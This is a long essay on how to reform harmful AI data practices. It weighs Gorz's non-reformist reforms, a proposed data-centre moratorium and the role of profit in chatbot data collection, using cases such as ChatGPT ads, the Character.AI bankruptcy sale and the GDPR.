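A payment that gives the hiker a reason to hope Meta collects more data is a small reform that could block a larger one. Socialists have argued about such reforms for more than a century.

In *Evolutionary Socialism* (1899), the German socialist Eduard Bernstein argued that capitalism was not about to collapse and that his party should stop planning for it. He pointed to factory laws, freer trade unions and more democratic local government as signs that workers were already gaining ground. He wrote that the movement meant everything to him, and what people usually called the final aim of socialism meant nothing. Rosa Luxemburg replied in *Reform or Revolution* that socialists should fight for reforms, but as a means to social revolution. Without that aim, she thought, the labour movement was trying in vain to repair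 capitalism.

### Gorz's distinction

The Austrian-French writer André Gorz tried to get past this quarrel in his 1964 book, *A Strategy for Labor*. He thought communist parties had wasted thirty years waiting for a crash, while workers in rich countries had gained something to lose. He proposed that they fight for a particular kind of limited change.

Gorz calls a reform reformist if it starts from what is practicable within the existing system, and non-reformist if it starts from what people need, even if the system cannot yet accommodate it. To protect the hiker's photographs, a company lawyer might suggest a clearer notice about AI training, because Meta can add one without changing anything else. Someone who starts from the hiker's needs might suggest that Meta may train on users' photographs only for purposes that an elected council of users has approved. Both changes are limited and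 leave Meta in private hands, but the second takes a decision away from the company.

In *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, Mark and Paul Engler (2021) draw three features of a non-reformist reform from Gorz's work: it is a step towards something larger, people win it through their own pressure, and it leaves them with more power than before. The second is the least obvious, since a raise of a dollar an hour is worth the same whether workers strike for it or the employer offers it. But after a strike, workers know they can win another. By this standard, Meta's suspension of keystroke logging after a staff petition may matter more than if managers had suspended it unprompted.

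Gorz expected the system to whittle down every gain from reform unless the movement quickly followed it with new demands, but he thought people had to take that risk. He also said that the same proposal could either open the way to larger change or block it. For example, a programme to build 500,000 homes might subsidise developers, or it might take over their land and make building a public service.

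This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. If a reform does not lead to larger change, a follower of Gorz can always decide afterwards that it was reformist from the start. The distinction is useful only if people can apply it before they know the outcome.

### Green's greedy algorithm

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Ben Green (2018) applies Gorz's distinction to his own field. Data scientists who build tools for courts, police or welfare offices often answer critics by saying that we should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Green replies that these data scientists rarely define "good", so the phrase covers projects that make the police more accountable as well as projects that help the police classify gang crimes. He adds that they treat the perfect as a fantasy that nobody needs to discuss. Green argues that two small improvements can lead to very different societies,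 and people can't choose sensibly between them without some idea of the society they want.

He compares the usual approach to a greedy algorithm, which always takes whichever next step brings the largest immediate gain. It can get stuck at a local maximum, a point that is better than everything near it but worse than something further away. By always walking uphill in thick fog, the hiker may end up on top of a small hill beside the mountain, and would have to go down first to reach the mountain.

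Green's main example is cash bail, the American practice of making people pay to leave jail before their trial. Some reformers wanted to replace it with an algorithm that estimates how likely each defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges would detain the people with high scores. Green objects that these reformers would improve how courts choose whom to lock up before trial without asking whether courts should lock up unconvicted people at all. The scores can make detention look scientific, and officials can take credit for a reform while resisting a bigger one.

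He proposes ending both cash bail and pretrial detention instead. He thinks this is attainable, and cites polls in which 46% of American voters supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it, and 71% of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Neither figure shows support for releasing everyone accused of a violent crime.

The two reforms have been less opposed in practice than Green suggests. New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017 while adopting risk scores, and its jails then held fewer people awaiting trial. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023. But both states still let judges detain people they consider dangerous, which is the practice that troubles Green most.

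### When small steps work

A series of small reforms can solve some data problems, even without an overall plan. For example, a company can encrypt its chat logs, then let fewer employees open them, then delete them sooner. Each step helps, and none gets in the way of the next.

Reforms to consent can make larger change harder. Legislators can require plainer wording, then bigger buttons, then an easier way to refuse, and each change gives users a better choice. But suppose Adam willingly shares a photo and the police detain Ben because of it. None of these changes, even together, would protect Ben. To protect him, legislators would have to give up the principle that one person's agreement makes the use of data lawful, and by then companies would have spent years building their products and legal defences around it.

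Small reforms can change the politics that make larger ones possible. A new law can create inspectors who discover other abuses, or people who benefit from it and will defend it. It can also satisfy just enough voters that the campaign for further change collapses. A small reform should therefore be judged by how it changes the chances of a larger one, as well as by how much good it does itself.

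Suppose a data practice does 100 units of harm a year, and Congress has a 10% chance each year of banning it. The average wait for a ban is ten years. A small reform would reduce the harm to 70 units a year in the meantime, but it might also change the chance of a ban:

| | Harm per year | Yearly chance of a ban | Average wait | Expected harm before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No small reform** | 100 | 10% | 10 years | 1,000 |
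| **It helps the campaign** | 70 | 14% | about 7 years | 500 |
| **It makes no difference** | 70 | 10% | 10 years | 700 |
| **It weakens the campaign** | 70 | 5% | 20 years | 1,400 |

The small reform does more harm than good only if it pushes the yearly chance of a ban below 7%. A small reform is worth having unless it cuts the chance of the larger reform by a bigger proportion than it cuts the harm. Someone who rejects a reform that would remove half the harm must therefore believe it would more than halve the chance of a ban. That may sometimes be true, but people who reject compromises seldom try to show it. A very weak reform is easier to reject, because even a small drop in the chance of a ban can outweigh the benefit of removing 2% of the harm.

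### The case for gradual change

The ban also looks too good in the table, which shows what would happen if it worked. Nobody knows all the effects of a large change beforehand. A law against all scraping, for example, might also stop search engines, libraries that archive the web, and researchers who study what platforms show people. If legislators first banned only the scraping of children's photographs, they would do less good but could see what went wrong before extending the rule. The philosopher Karl Popper defended piecemeal reform on these grounds in 1945, arguing that people can learn from a small mistake but can hardly tell which part of an enormous change caused the trouble.

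Large changes are also hard to undo. If a government nationalised OpenAI and ran it badly, it could not easily bring back the investors and engineers who had left. Bernstein thought that a steady advance offered "a greater security for lasting success" than a crash. A better law in twenty years does nothing for the people a practice harms today, and campaigners who turn down a partial remedy are usually not the people it would have helped.

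British factory law supports the gradualists. Zuboff compares remedies that accept the taking of data to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work, and Britain ended child labour in factories through this kind of negotiation. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and appointed inspectors. The inspectors' reports helped make the case for later laws, and in 1864 Parliament extended the rules to the potteries, whose owners had asked for them.

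Green answers part of this well. He does not reject small reforms, and he concedes that nobody can reach or even define a perfect society. He asks reformers to compare a proposal with other possible reforms, not just with doing nothing, as they usually do. Ending cash bail was itself a limited change. Uncertainty can also be a reason to act sooner as well as a reason for caution, because some data practices are hard to reverse. A government can repeal a bad privacy law, but changing the rules later won't remove what a model has learned from the hiker's photographs, and more of this happens while the government waits for more evidence.

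### A pause on data centres

American politicians are having the same argument about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop companies from building or upgrading them for AI. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would keep the pause in place until Congress passed laws requiring the federal government to approve AI products before release, including by checking that they don't threaten privacy and civil rights. The laws would also have to make AI companies share their wealth with the public and give communities the power to reject a new data centre.

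The sponsors of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act say that AI is moving faster than Congress can follow. A pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and more than 100 communities had already imposed pauses of their own. Ocasio-Cortez blamed the lack of federal law for sexual deepfakes, higher electricity bills and immigration officers using AI companies to watch Americans.

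The bill cleverly gives AI companies a reason to want a law, though its sponsors say little about this. The companies now gain when Congress does nothing, because they can carry on as before, but during a moratorium delay would cost them money. That would be a real shift of power, and Gorz would probably have approved. But the companies would lobby for the weakest law they could get, and a later Congress could lift the pause without meeting the conditions.

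The bill is quite an indirect remedy for harmful data practices. Privacy is one item in its proposed review, but it sets no rules on scraping, training on people's conversations or data labellers' pay. Meta could keep training models on the hiker's photographs in its existing data centres.

Michael Kwet, a critic of digital colonialism, thinks the bill accepts far too much. In Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, he wrote that such moratoriums will "at best erect speedbumps" for the big technology companies. Congress could forbid AI that spies on workers, he argues, but corporations would keep the ability to spy as long as they own the systems, and a later government could let them use it again. He also objects that the sponsors want to share the wealth among Americans, even though AI companies draw on people and resources all over the world. Kwet wants to abolish Big Tech and put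 AI under the ownership of workers and communities. He grants that people may still call for moratoriums, but fears that this one would give a false impression of change.

Kwet is right that safeguards can be switched off, and this is true of every privacy law. It would also be true under public ownership. Kwet thinks that equals who owned the technology together would be unlikely to put themselves under surveillance. But a majority might still choose to watch a minority, as the voters who support TattooView AI's police customers do, and that majority would then own the surveillance technology. Kwet also doesn't explain how people who can't yet pass a moratorium could abolish the companies that oppose it, whereas Gorz argued that they have to win smaller fights first.

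The moratorium bill has not become law. The Associated Press judged in March that it was unlikely to advance. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, but by the end of August both chambers had only sent the bills to committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Two weeks later, current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

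Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the main House committee handling the bill, remains firmly opposed. Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, may replace him in January. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported in July that Pallone was himself threatening a national moratorium. But bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to start again, and President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto any bill that passes. A policy analyst quoted in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) expected a similar bill in the new Congress but could not say how far it would get.

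Edwards reported that Senate Democrats blocked a much smaller reform, the Ratepayer Protection Act, after their leader Chuck Schumer called it "toothless". The act would have required states to consider standards for dividing up the cost of data centres' electricity. The Democrats backed stronger bills, including one that would make the largest data centres pay for the grid connections and capacity they need. Requiring states only to consider standards would remove very little harm, so by the reasoning in the table the Democrats risked little by refusing. Voters also seem to want more. In November, they supported some kind of restriction or ban in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres.

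### Three questions for any reform

Campaigners have drawn up many tests for deciding which reforms to support. Waging Nonviolence's *Making our demands both practical and visionary* collects several, including whether a reform spreads power or concentrates it, and whether the movement will have to undo it later. For data practices, most of what matters is covered by asking whether a reform reduces the practice, whether it shifts power towards the people whose data companies use, and whether it makes further reform easier.

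Consent banners, the pop-ups that ask whether a website may track its visitors, can reduce tracking if refusing takes a single click. When Apple gave iPhone owners a simple choice about whether Facebook could track them, most refused. But the company that wants the data usually designs the banner, and it can ask again after a visitor refuses. The banner may also make a stricter law harder to pass, because companies can argue that their users have already agreed to tracking.

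A data dividend would leave data collection unchanged and give everyone who receives the payments a stake in its expansion. It would shift power only if voting rights came with the money, as they would with the shares in Sanders's proposed fund.

A ban on face recognition does better, though much depends on whom it covers. San Francisco's 2019 ban applies to the city's own agencies, including the police, but not to shops or social networks. A general ban would protect people who never agreed to anything, because nobody else's consent could make the use lawful. It would also be simpler to enforce, because an inspector would only have to find out whether a company used the technology, not whether millions of people had consented. And if companies can't sell face recognition, they can't use profits from it to fight the next law. They might switch to identifying people by their walk or phone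 signals, so legislators would do better to ban the identification of strangers in public by any method. Legislators might still want exceptions, for instance for a blind person whose glasses can recognise friends.

A ban on selling chat logs would change little at the largest companies. OpenAI says it doesn't sell users' data to advertisers, and Meta can use conversations to choose ads without sharing those conversations with anyone. The ban would mainly affect smaller firms, such as a failing start-up whose chat logs are its most valuable asset. That would protect some very private conversations and might establish in law that chats deserve special treatment. It could also strengthen OpenAI and Meta, which have plenty of their own chats and don't need to buy any. A ban on using chats to choose ads, even if the chats are never sold, would cost both companies money, and they would fight it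 much harder.

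## Does profit explain how AI data is collected?

Advertising gives Meta and OpenAI an obvious reason to use people's chats. But they also collect data that no advertiser pays for, and charities and universities have also copied enormous amounts of data from the web. If profit explains these practices, companies with different sources of income should treat data differently, and non-profits should collect little of it.

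### Six companies with the same default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI treat what people type into their chatbots. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find notices that appeared only there. They hand-coded the resulting 28 documents, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law.

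All six companies appear to train on people's chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training. King and colleagues relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot about keeping and reviewing interactions to improve its services, including AI models. Meta doesn't describe a clear way to opt out.

The companies differ more in how long they keep chats. Google keeps them for 18 months by default, or for three years if human reviewers have read them. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Meta sets only a loose limit, promising to keep information no longer than it needs to for its products, its legal obligations and the protection of its own or others' interests.

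The companies also differ in how they treat children. Anthropic accepts no users under 18, while Microsoft accepts them but does not train on their chats. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 and don't mention treating them differently, so King and colleagues infer that both probably train on their chats. They infer the same about Amazon. The lack of a stated exception is weak evidence, but the policies give parents nothing stronger.

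A privacy policy records what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it actually does. Even so, the source of revenue mattered surprisingly little. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, Amazon from shopping and cloud computing, and Anthropic from subscriptions and business contracts, but all three have the same default. King and colleagues point to a shortage of text. Developers say they have already scraped as much of the English-language web as they can, and more websites now block their crawlers, so their own users' conversations are an obvious next source. We would expect this if competition forces companies to take cheap data, whoever their customers are.

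### Who gets better terms

Companies do make exceptions, but mainly for organisations:

| Product | Who pays | Trains on chats by default | Uses chats to choose ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta AI** | Advertisers | Yes | Yes, in most regions |
| **ChatGPT Free and Go** | Advertisers, and Go users | Yes | Yes |
| **ChatGPT Plus** | The user | Yes | No |
| **ChatGPT Enterprise** | An organisation | No | No |
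| **Claude Free, Pro and Max** | Pro and Max users | Yes | No |
| **Claude for Work** | An organisation | No | No |

If the hiker asks ChatGPT about Alpine trails on a free account, the question may bring up an ad, and OpenAI may train on it. A Plus account, which costs $20 a month in the United States, has no ads, but OpenAI still trains on the question unless the hiker has opted out. On an employer's Enterprise account, OpenAI by default neither shows ads nor trains on the question. An individual who pays therefore avoids the ads but gets no better default on training.

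Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* exempts its products for governments and education from the consumer terms, along with those for businesses. A student who uses Claude through a university may therefore have better terms than one who pays for a personal subscription. Bargaining power explains this better than the customer's wish for profit, because the university has lawyers to read the contract and can take thousands of users elsewhere.

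Law is also part of the explanation. Under European data protection law, a company that handles personal data on a client's behalf may use it only as the client instructs. So a developer that wanted to train on a university's chats would usually need the university's agreement, regardless of which had more bargaining power.

### Anthropic changes its default

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if they had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user opts out. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and after that had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic said the data would improve future models and help it detect scams and abuse. It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if not.

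Anthropic sold subscriptions and business contracts before and after this change, so its source of revenue can't explain the change. Its larger rivals were already training on their users' chats. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as Birch when Alder collects data, and it did what the example predicts. But Anthropic did not give competition as its reason, and a developer without rivals might also want better data. The change is good evidence that charging for a product doesn't protect its users' data, but it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive.

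### What changed when ChatGPT got ads

OpenAI is a clearer test because it added a new source of revenue to an existing product. It started testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that the company extended the ads to 89 countries in October and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

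Only people on the Free and Go plans see ads in ChatGPT. If they have personalisation turned on, OpenAI can choose ads using their past chats and ChatGPT's saved memories as well as the current conversation, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. It doesn't yet offer this personalisation in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or in conversations about health or politics. People on the Free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features.

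The ads brought new kinds of data collection. The Keyword reported that OpenAI now receives purchase information from advertisers and shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. OpenAI turned on marketing cookies by default for free users but exempted Plus and Enterprise subscribers. Advertisers can also put OpenAI's tracking code on their websites. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) describes a test of American telehealth sites in which this code sent OpenAI the full web address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

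The introduction of ads to ChatGPT is about as close as anyone is likely to get to an experiment on the effect of advertising. The company and the chatbot stayed the same, but the ads brought data collection that answering questions had never required. OpenAI may want still more data, because better targeting is an obvious way to earn more from each user. At the end of August it had over a billion weekly users, and its ads were earning roughly a dollar a year for each of them, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. Ad revenue per user will probably rise even without better targeting, since many of those users couldn't yet see ads.

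Meta's chatbot carries no ads, but Meta uses people's conversations with it to help choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Zoltan found no setting that turns this off, although people can keep their WhatsApp chats separate. Meta doesn't do this in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to personalise its chatbot's answers. People can turn that personalisation off, but Meta will still collect the data, according to *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026).

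### Do subscription companies fit Zuboff's model?

In Zuboff's model, companies sell predictions made from behavioural surplus, which is data beyond what they need to run and improve a service. Anthropic sells no such predictions. It promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads. In its example, if someone mentions having trouble sleeping, an assistant funded by advertisers would have a reason to look for something to sell, while one without ads could simply discuss the causes. Anthropic also argued that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it.

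That argument supports Zuboff, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in making its rivals' ads look bad. Anthropic's promise about ads does not cover training, and the company left room to change it, saying it would explain its reasons if it did.

Whether training data counts as surplus in Zuboff's sense depends on whose service it improves. Claude also works for people who don't let Anthropic train on their chats, so Anthropic doesn't need five years of a user's chats to run it. The chats may improve a later model, but by then the user may have cancelled the subscription, and the improvement will benefit other people. Zuboff's definition doesn't settle whether such chats are surplus. It would be simpler to say that subscription companies take part in data extraction without practising surveillance capitalism.

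Chatbot companies that don't show ads can still pass user data to advertising companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found six of nine chatbots sending trackers the titles of chats or links to them. Shared pages from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, sent TikTok a screenshot, although Zoltan found no sign that Grok had launched ads. The companies probably use trackers to see which ads for their own products bring in customers.

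### Character.AI sells its users' chats

Character.AI let people talk for weeks or months with invented characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. The company sold subscriptions and kept every chat on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In 2025, after families sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale.

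The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which data Character.AI could sell, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states had also drawn up nine conditions for the sale, but Rijo found none of them in the company's draft contract (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

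In mid-November Character.AI chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered the day before, as the opening bid for its app and user data. The deal required a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

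By then 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C., had asked the court to reject the sale. They said the sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The attorneys general quoted Character.AI's assurance that it did not sell personal information.

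Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney bought a licence to some of Character.AI's technology for $20 million. The Character.AI Team (2026) said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that user data would move with the platform, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not. The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Counting only American accounts, that is little more than a dollar each, and the price also covered the brand and the AI models. Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the sale still needed approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

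Excluding minors is a gain, and pressure from the states probably helped. But Character.AI had already closed its main product to minors, so their accounts can't have been worth much to a buyer. A buyer may still get the chats of teenagers who lied about their age when they signed up.

The case supports critics of capitalism in one respect. Character.AI's managers may have meant their assurance about selling data, but a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, and chats are an asset. A company may therefore keep such an assurance only while it is solvent. However, the creditors' power comes from bankruptcy law, which Congress could change, and charities can go bankrupt too. A non-profit buyer doesn't remove the problem either. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its founder's non-profit institute bought it and acquired the genetic data of millions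 of customers.

### Charities and universities that scrape

Common Crawl is an American non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 so that researchers and small companies could use the kind of web archive that only a company like Google could otherwise afford. In 2020 OpenAI drew about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, from a filtered version of this archive.

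The German non-profit LAION used Common Crawl to find captioned pictures, and in 2022 it published links to 5.85 billion of them. Its volunteers, led by the Hamburg schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, wanted to keep a few big companies from controlling AI. They did not ask the people in the pictures for permission. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found that the dataset included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it until it had removed those links.

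OpenAI was a non-profit, with no shareholders to enrich, when it began training models on other people's writing. It trained the first GPT model in 2018 on about 7,000 self-published books, which researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT had copied from the website Smashwords. For GPT-2, introduced in February 2019, it scraped 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It announced its for-profit arm a month later. Someone who thinks capitalism is necessary for scraping could answer that OpenAI's donors were technology investors and that it already saw Google as a rival.

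University researchers did much the same with faces. In *About Face* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed more than 100 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019. Early researchers photographed people who had agreed to take part. As methods came to need more pictures, researchers turned to the web and gradually stopped asking for consent. The University of Washington's MegaFace dataset contained 4.7 million photos from the website Flickr. Researchers at Duke University filmed more than 2,000 people walking across the campus and put the footage online. Researchers at the University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus photographed students from about 150 metres away without their knowledge.

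These researchers wanted to publish papers and get better results on shared tests. Two university labs can be in the same trap as Alder and Birch, competing for citations instead of sales. If only one lab asks everyone for permission, the other will have a larger dataset and probably the more influential paper. Competition can therefore encourage people to take data without permission even when nobody expects a profit.

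Universities have used cheap labelling too. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford hired tens of thousands of people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to build ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. In a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk workers, Kotaro Hara and colleagues estimated that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. A company ran the marketplace, but the low pay saved money for universities as well as companies.

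Some non-profits do behave better. The Allen Institute for AI, working with university researchers, offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let it collect and publish their chats. It gathered about a million conversations this way for a research dataset called WildChat. The institute wanted much the same material as Anthropic and OpenAI but asked for it openly and gave something in return. People who accepted may still have revealed things about their friends and relatives, who had no say.

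### From university papers to surveillance patents

Academic research can also supply the methods that others use for surveillance. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and their colleagues (2023) traced this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They analysed three decades of research papers and patents that cited them, more than 40,000 documents in total. *Nature* published a revised version in 2025.

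The large majority of the papers and patents that the researchers read closely described technology for extracting data about people. Across the whole collection, the number of papers that led to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and more than 11,000 such patents drew on the research. If patents cited an institution's papers, surveillance patents usually cited most of those papers, and the same was true of countries and subfields. The researchers also found that authors often obscured the subject, for instance by calling people "objects".

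The study is strong evidence that the problem isn't limited to a few bad companies, but weaker evidence about what anyone built, because a company can cite a paper in a patent and never make the product. Part of the fivefold rise must come from the growth of the field, since researchers published far more papers of every kind in the 2010s.

Both sides of the dispute over profit can use these results. A critic of capitalism can say that universities do the early work at public expense and companies then patent the uses. But the results don't show why the researchers did the work, only how it was later used. A student building a program to recognise people from behind may be thinking about a difficult problem and a conference deadline rather than who will buy the cameras.

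### Surveillance without advertisers

East Germany is a cleaner test, because the state owned nearly all of its large industry. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. It left behind 111 kilometres of files. The Stasi, which had no advertisers or shareholders, collected data to find opponents of the government and to frighten everyone else.

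The Stasi kept its files mostly on paper, so its example is weak evidence of how a socialist state would train a chatbot. But it shows that a government can want nearly unlimited data about people without making money from it. Some Marxists would object that the Soviet bloc was "state capitalist", with officials in the place of owners. But if "capitalism" includes a planned economy with hardly any private firms, it is hard to say what ending capitalism would involve.

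China applies modern technology to the same purpose. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined an app, developed by a state-owned company, that police used in Xinjiang, where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in large numbers. Officials entered details such as people's blood type and the colour of their car, and the system flagged behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

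Profit is harder to separate from state control in China than in East Germany because private firms in China also sell surveillance equipment. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest and that it helped them suppress later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more products for ordinary customers. The governments bought the technology because they feared protest, and the companies profited from selling it.

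### What a non-profit can refuse to collect

Signal, a messaging app run by an American non-profit, collects very little user data. When a federal grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could hand over only the date the person had opened the account and the date of their last connection. It encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and designs its systems so that it doesn't learn who a user's contacts are.

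WhatsApp uses the same encryption method as Signal. Its founders avoided ads and for a time charged some users a dollar a year. Facebook (now Meta) bought WhatsApp in 2014, and two years later WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers and other account information with Facebook to improve its ads. Meta can't read the messages, but it knows much more about who uses WhatsApp, and when, than Signal knows about its users. Brian Acton, one of WhatsApp's founders, left Facebook in 2017 after disagreements over how to make money from the app, and put $50 million into starting the foundation behind Signal.

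This comparison is good evidence that ownership and revenue affect how much data an organisation collects. But WhatsApp was also a private company when it charged a dollar and showed no ads, so the profit motive alone can't explain the change. King and colleagues also name profitable companies that limit the user data they keep or train on, including Apple, which doesn't train on users' data, and Proton, which keeps no logs of what people type into its chatbot. Apple makes most of its money from devices and can use privacy to sell them.

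Signal's restraint is also expensive. In 2023 it estimated it would soon need about $50 million a year, which it raises from donations and large gifts like Acton's. A non-profit that wanted to build a leading chatbot would need far more money, and would gain much more from its users' data than a messaging service does. OpenAI faced this need for money and set up a profit-making arm.

### Can profit explain the exceptions?

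Critics of capitalism can fairly reply to most of these cases that non-profits and states depend on industry. Elbaz had earlier sold Google a company whose technology it used to build its advertising service for websites. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. The start-up Stability AI paid for some of LAION's computing and used its data to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "AI data laundering", because a non-profit or university collects the data under the more generous rules for research and a company then sells what it builds with the data. Meta and Microsoft confirm the general pattern in policies quoted by King and colleagues. Meta says it gets datasets from "research institutions and professional and non-profit groups", and Microsoft says it uses web crawls and standard research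 datasets.

States also buy data that companies collect. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2024, the head of the US National Security Agency acknowledged that the agency buys commercial records of internet traffic, some of it entirely within the United States. A government that can buy such records has less need to collect them itself and less reason to stop companies from collecting them.

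The reply explains much about the scale of these practices but less about how they began. Common Crawl had been copying the web for more than a decade before OpenAI and Anthropic gave it money, and Raji and Fried's survey begins in 1976. American defence and intelligence agencies funded some of the early work on face recognition because they wanted to identify people. Scientific ambition and state security can drive data collection without a profit motive, although companies can fund these pursuits, exploit them and make them worse.

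### Which claim survives

The claim that capitalism contributes to these practices is well supported. OpenAI began collecting new kinds of data when it began selling ads, and WhatsApp shared more data with Facebook after Facebook bought it. Money from AI companies also turned scraping by a few non-profits into the basis of a very large industry.

Capitalism is not strictly necessary for harmful data collection. The Stasi spied on people in East Germany, which had hardly any private industry. Non-profits and university labs have also scraped the web and collected images of faces without permission, although they worked in capitalist economies and sometimes with money from companies. Capitalism may still have been necessary for data collection on today's scale. This is plausible for American chatbots, which need billions of dollars from investors, but less so for surveillance, which the Chinese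 state can pay for itself.

The boldest claim, that ending capitalism would end harmful data practices, is the least plausible. It is strongest for tracking people to sell ads, because that practice depends on advertisers. But a law against targeted advertising would remove the same motive while leaving the rest of capitalism in place, as Zuboff wants. The claim is much weaker for scraping and surveillance. A government that abolished private companies would stop Meta from using people's chats to target ads, but its universities might still want to scrape photographs, and its police might still want to track people.

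## What privacy laws, lawsuits and settings have changed

Governments, courts and Apple have limited data practices, and researchers have measured some of the results. These limits can reduce how much data companies take, raise the price they pay for it, or stop certain companies from taking it. They can also only add paperwork, such as longer notices and more forms.

### Trackers on European websites

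The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent, and allows fines of up to 4% of the company's worldwide revenue.

For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing to browse from France. They counted the outside companies that each site connected to the visitor's browser, for instance to show ads, measure traffic or play videos. A week after the GDPR took effect, these connections had fallen by 15%. By the end of the year, the total had returned to its earlier level, although connections to advertising companies, which had initially dropped by 24%, were still down by 6%.

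Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained market share. Market concentration, the degree to which a few companies dominate, rose by 17% in the first week. This increase also faded by the end of the year, except in advertising. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked for consent, which suggests that the websites' choices caused the increase, rather than their visitors' choices.

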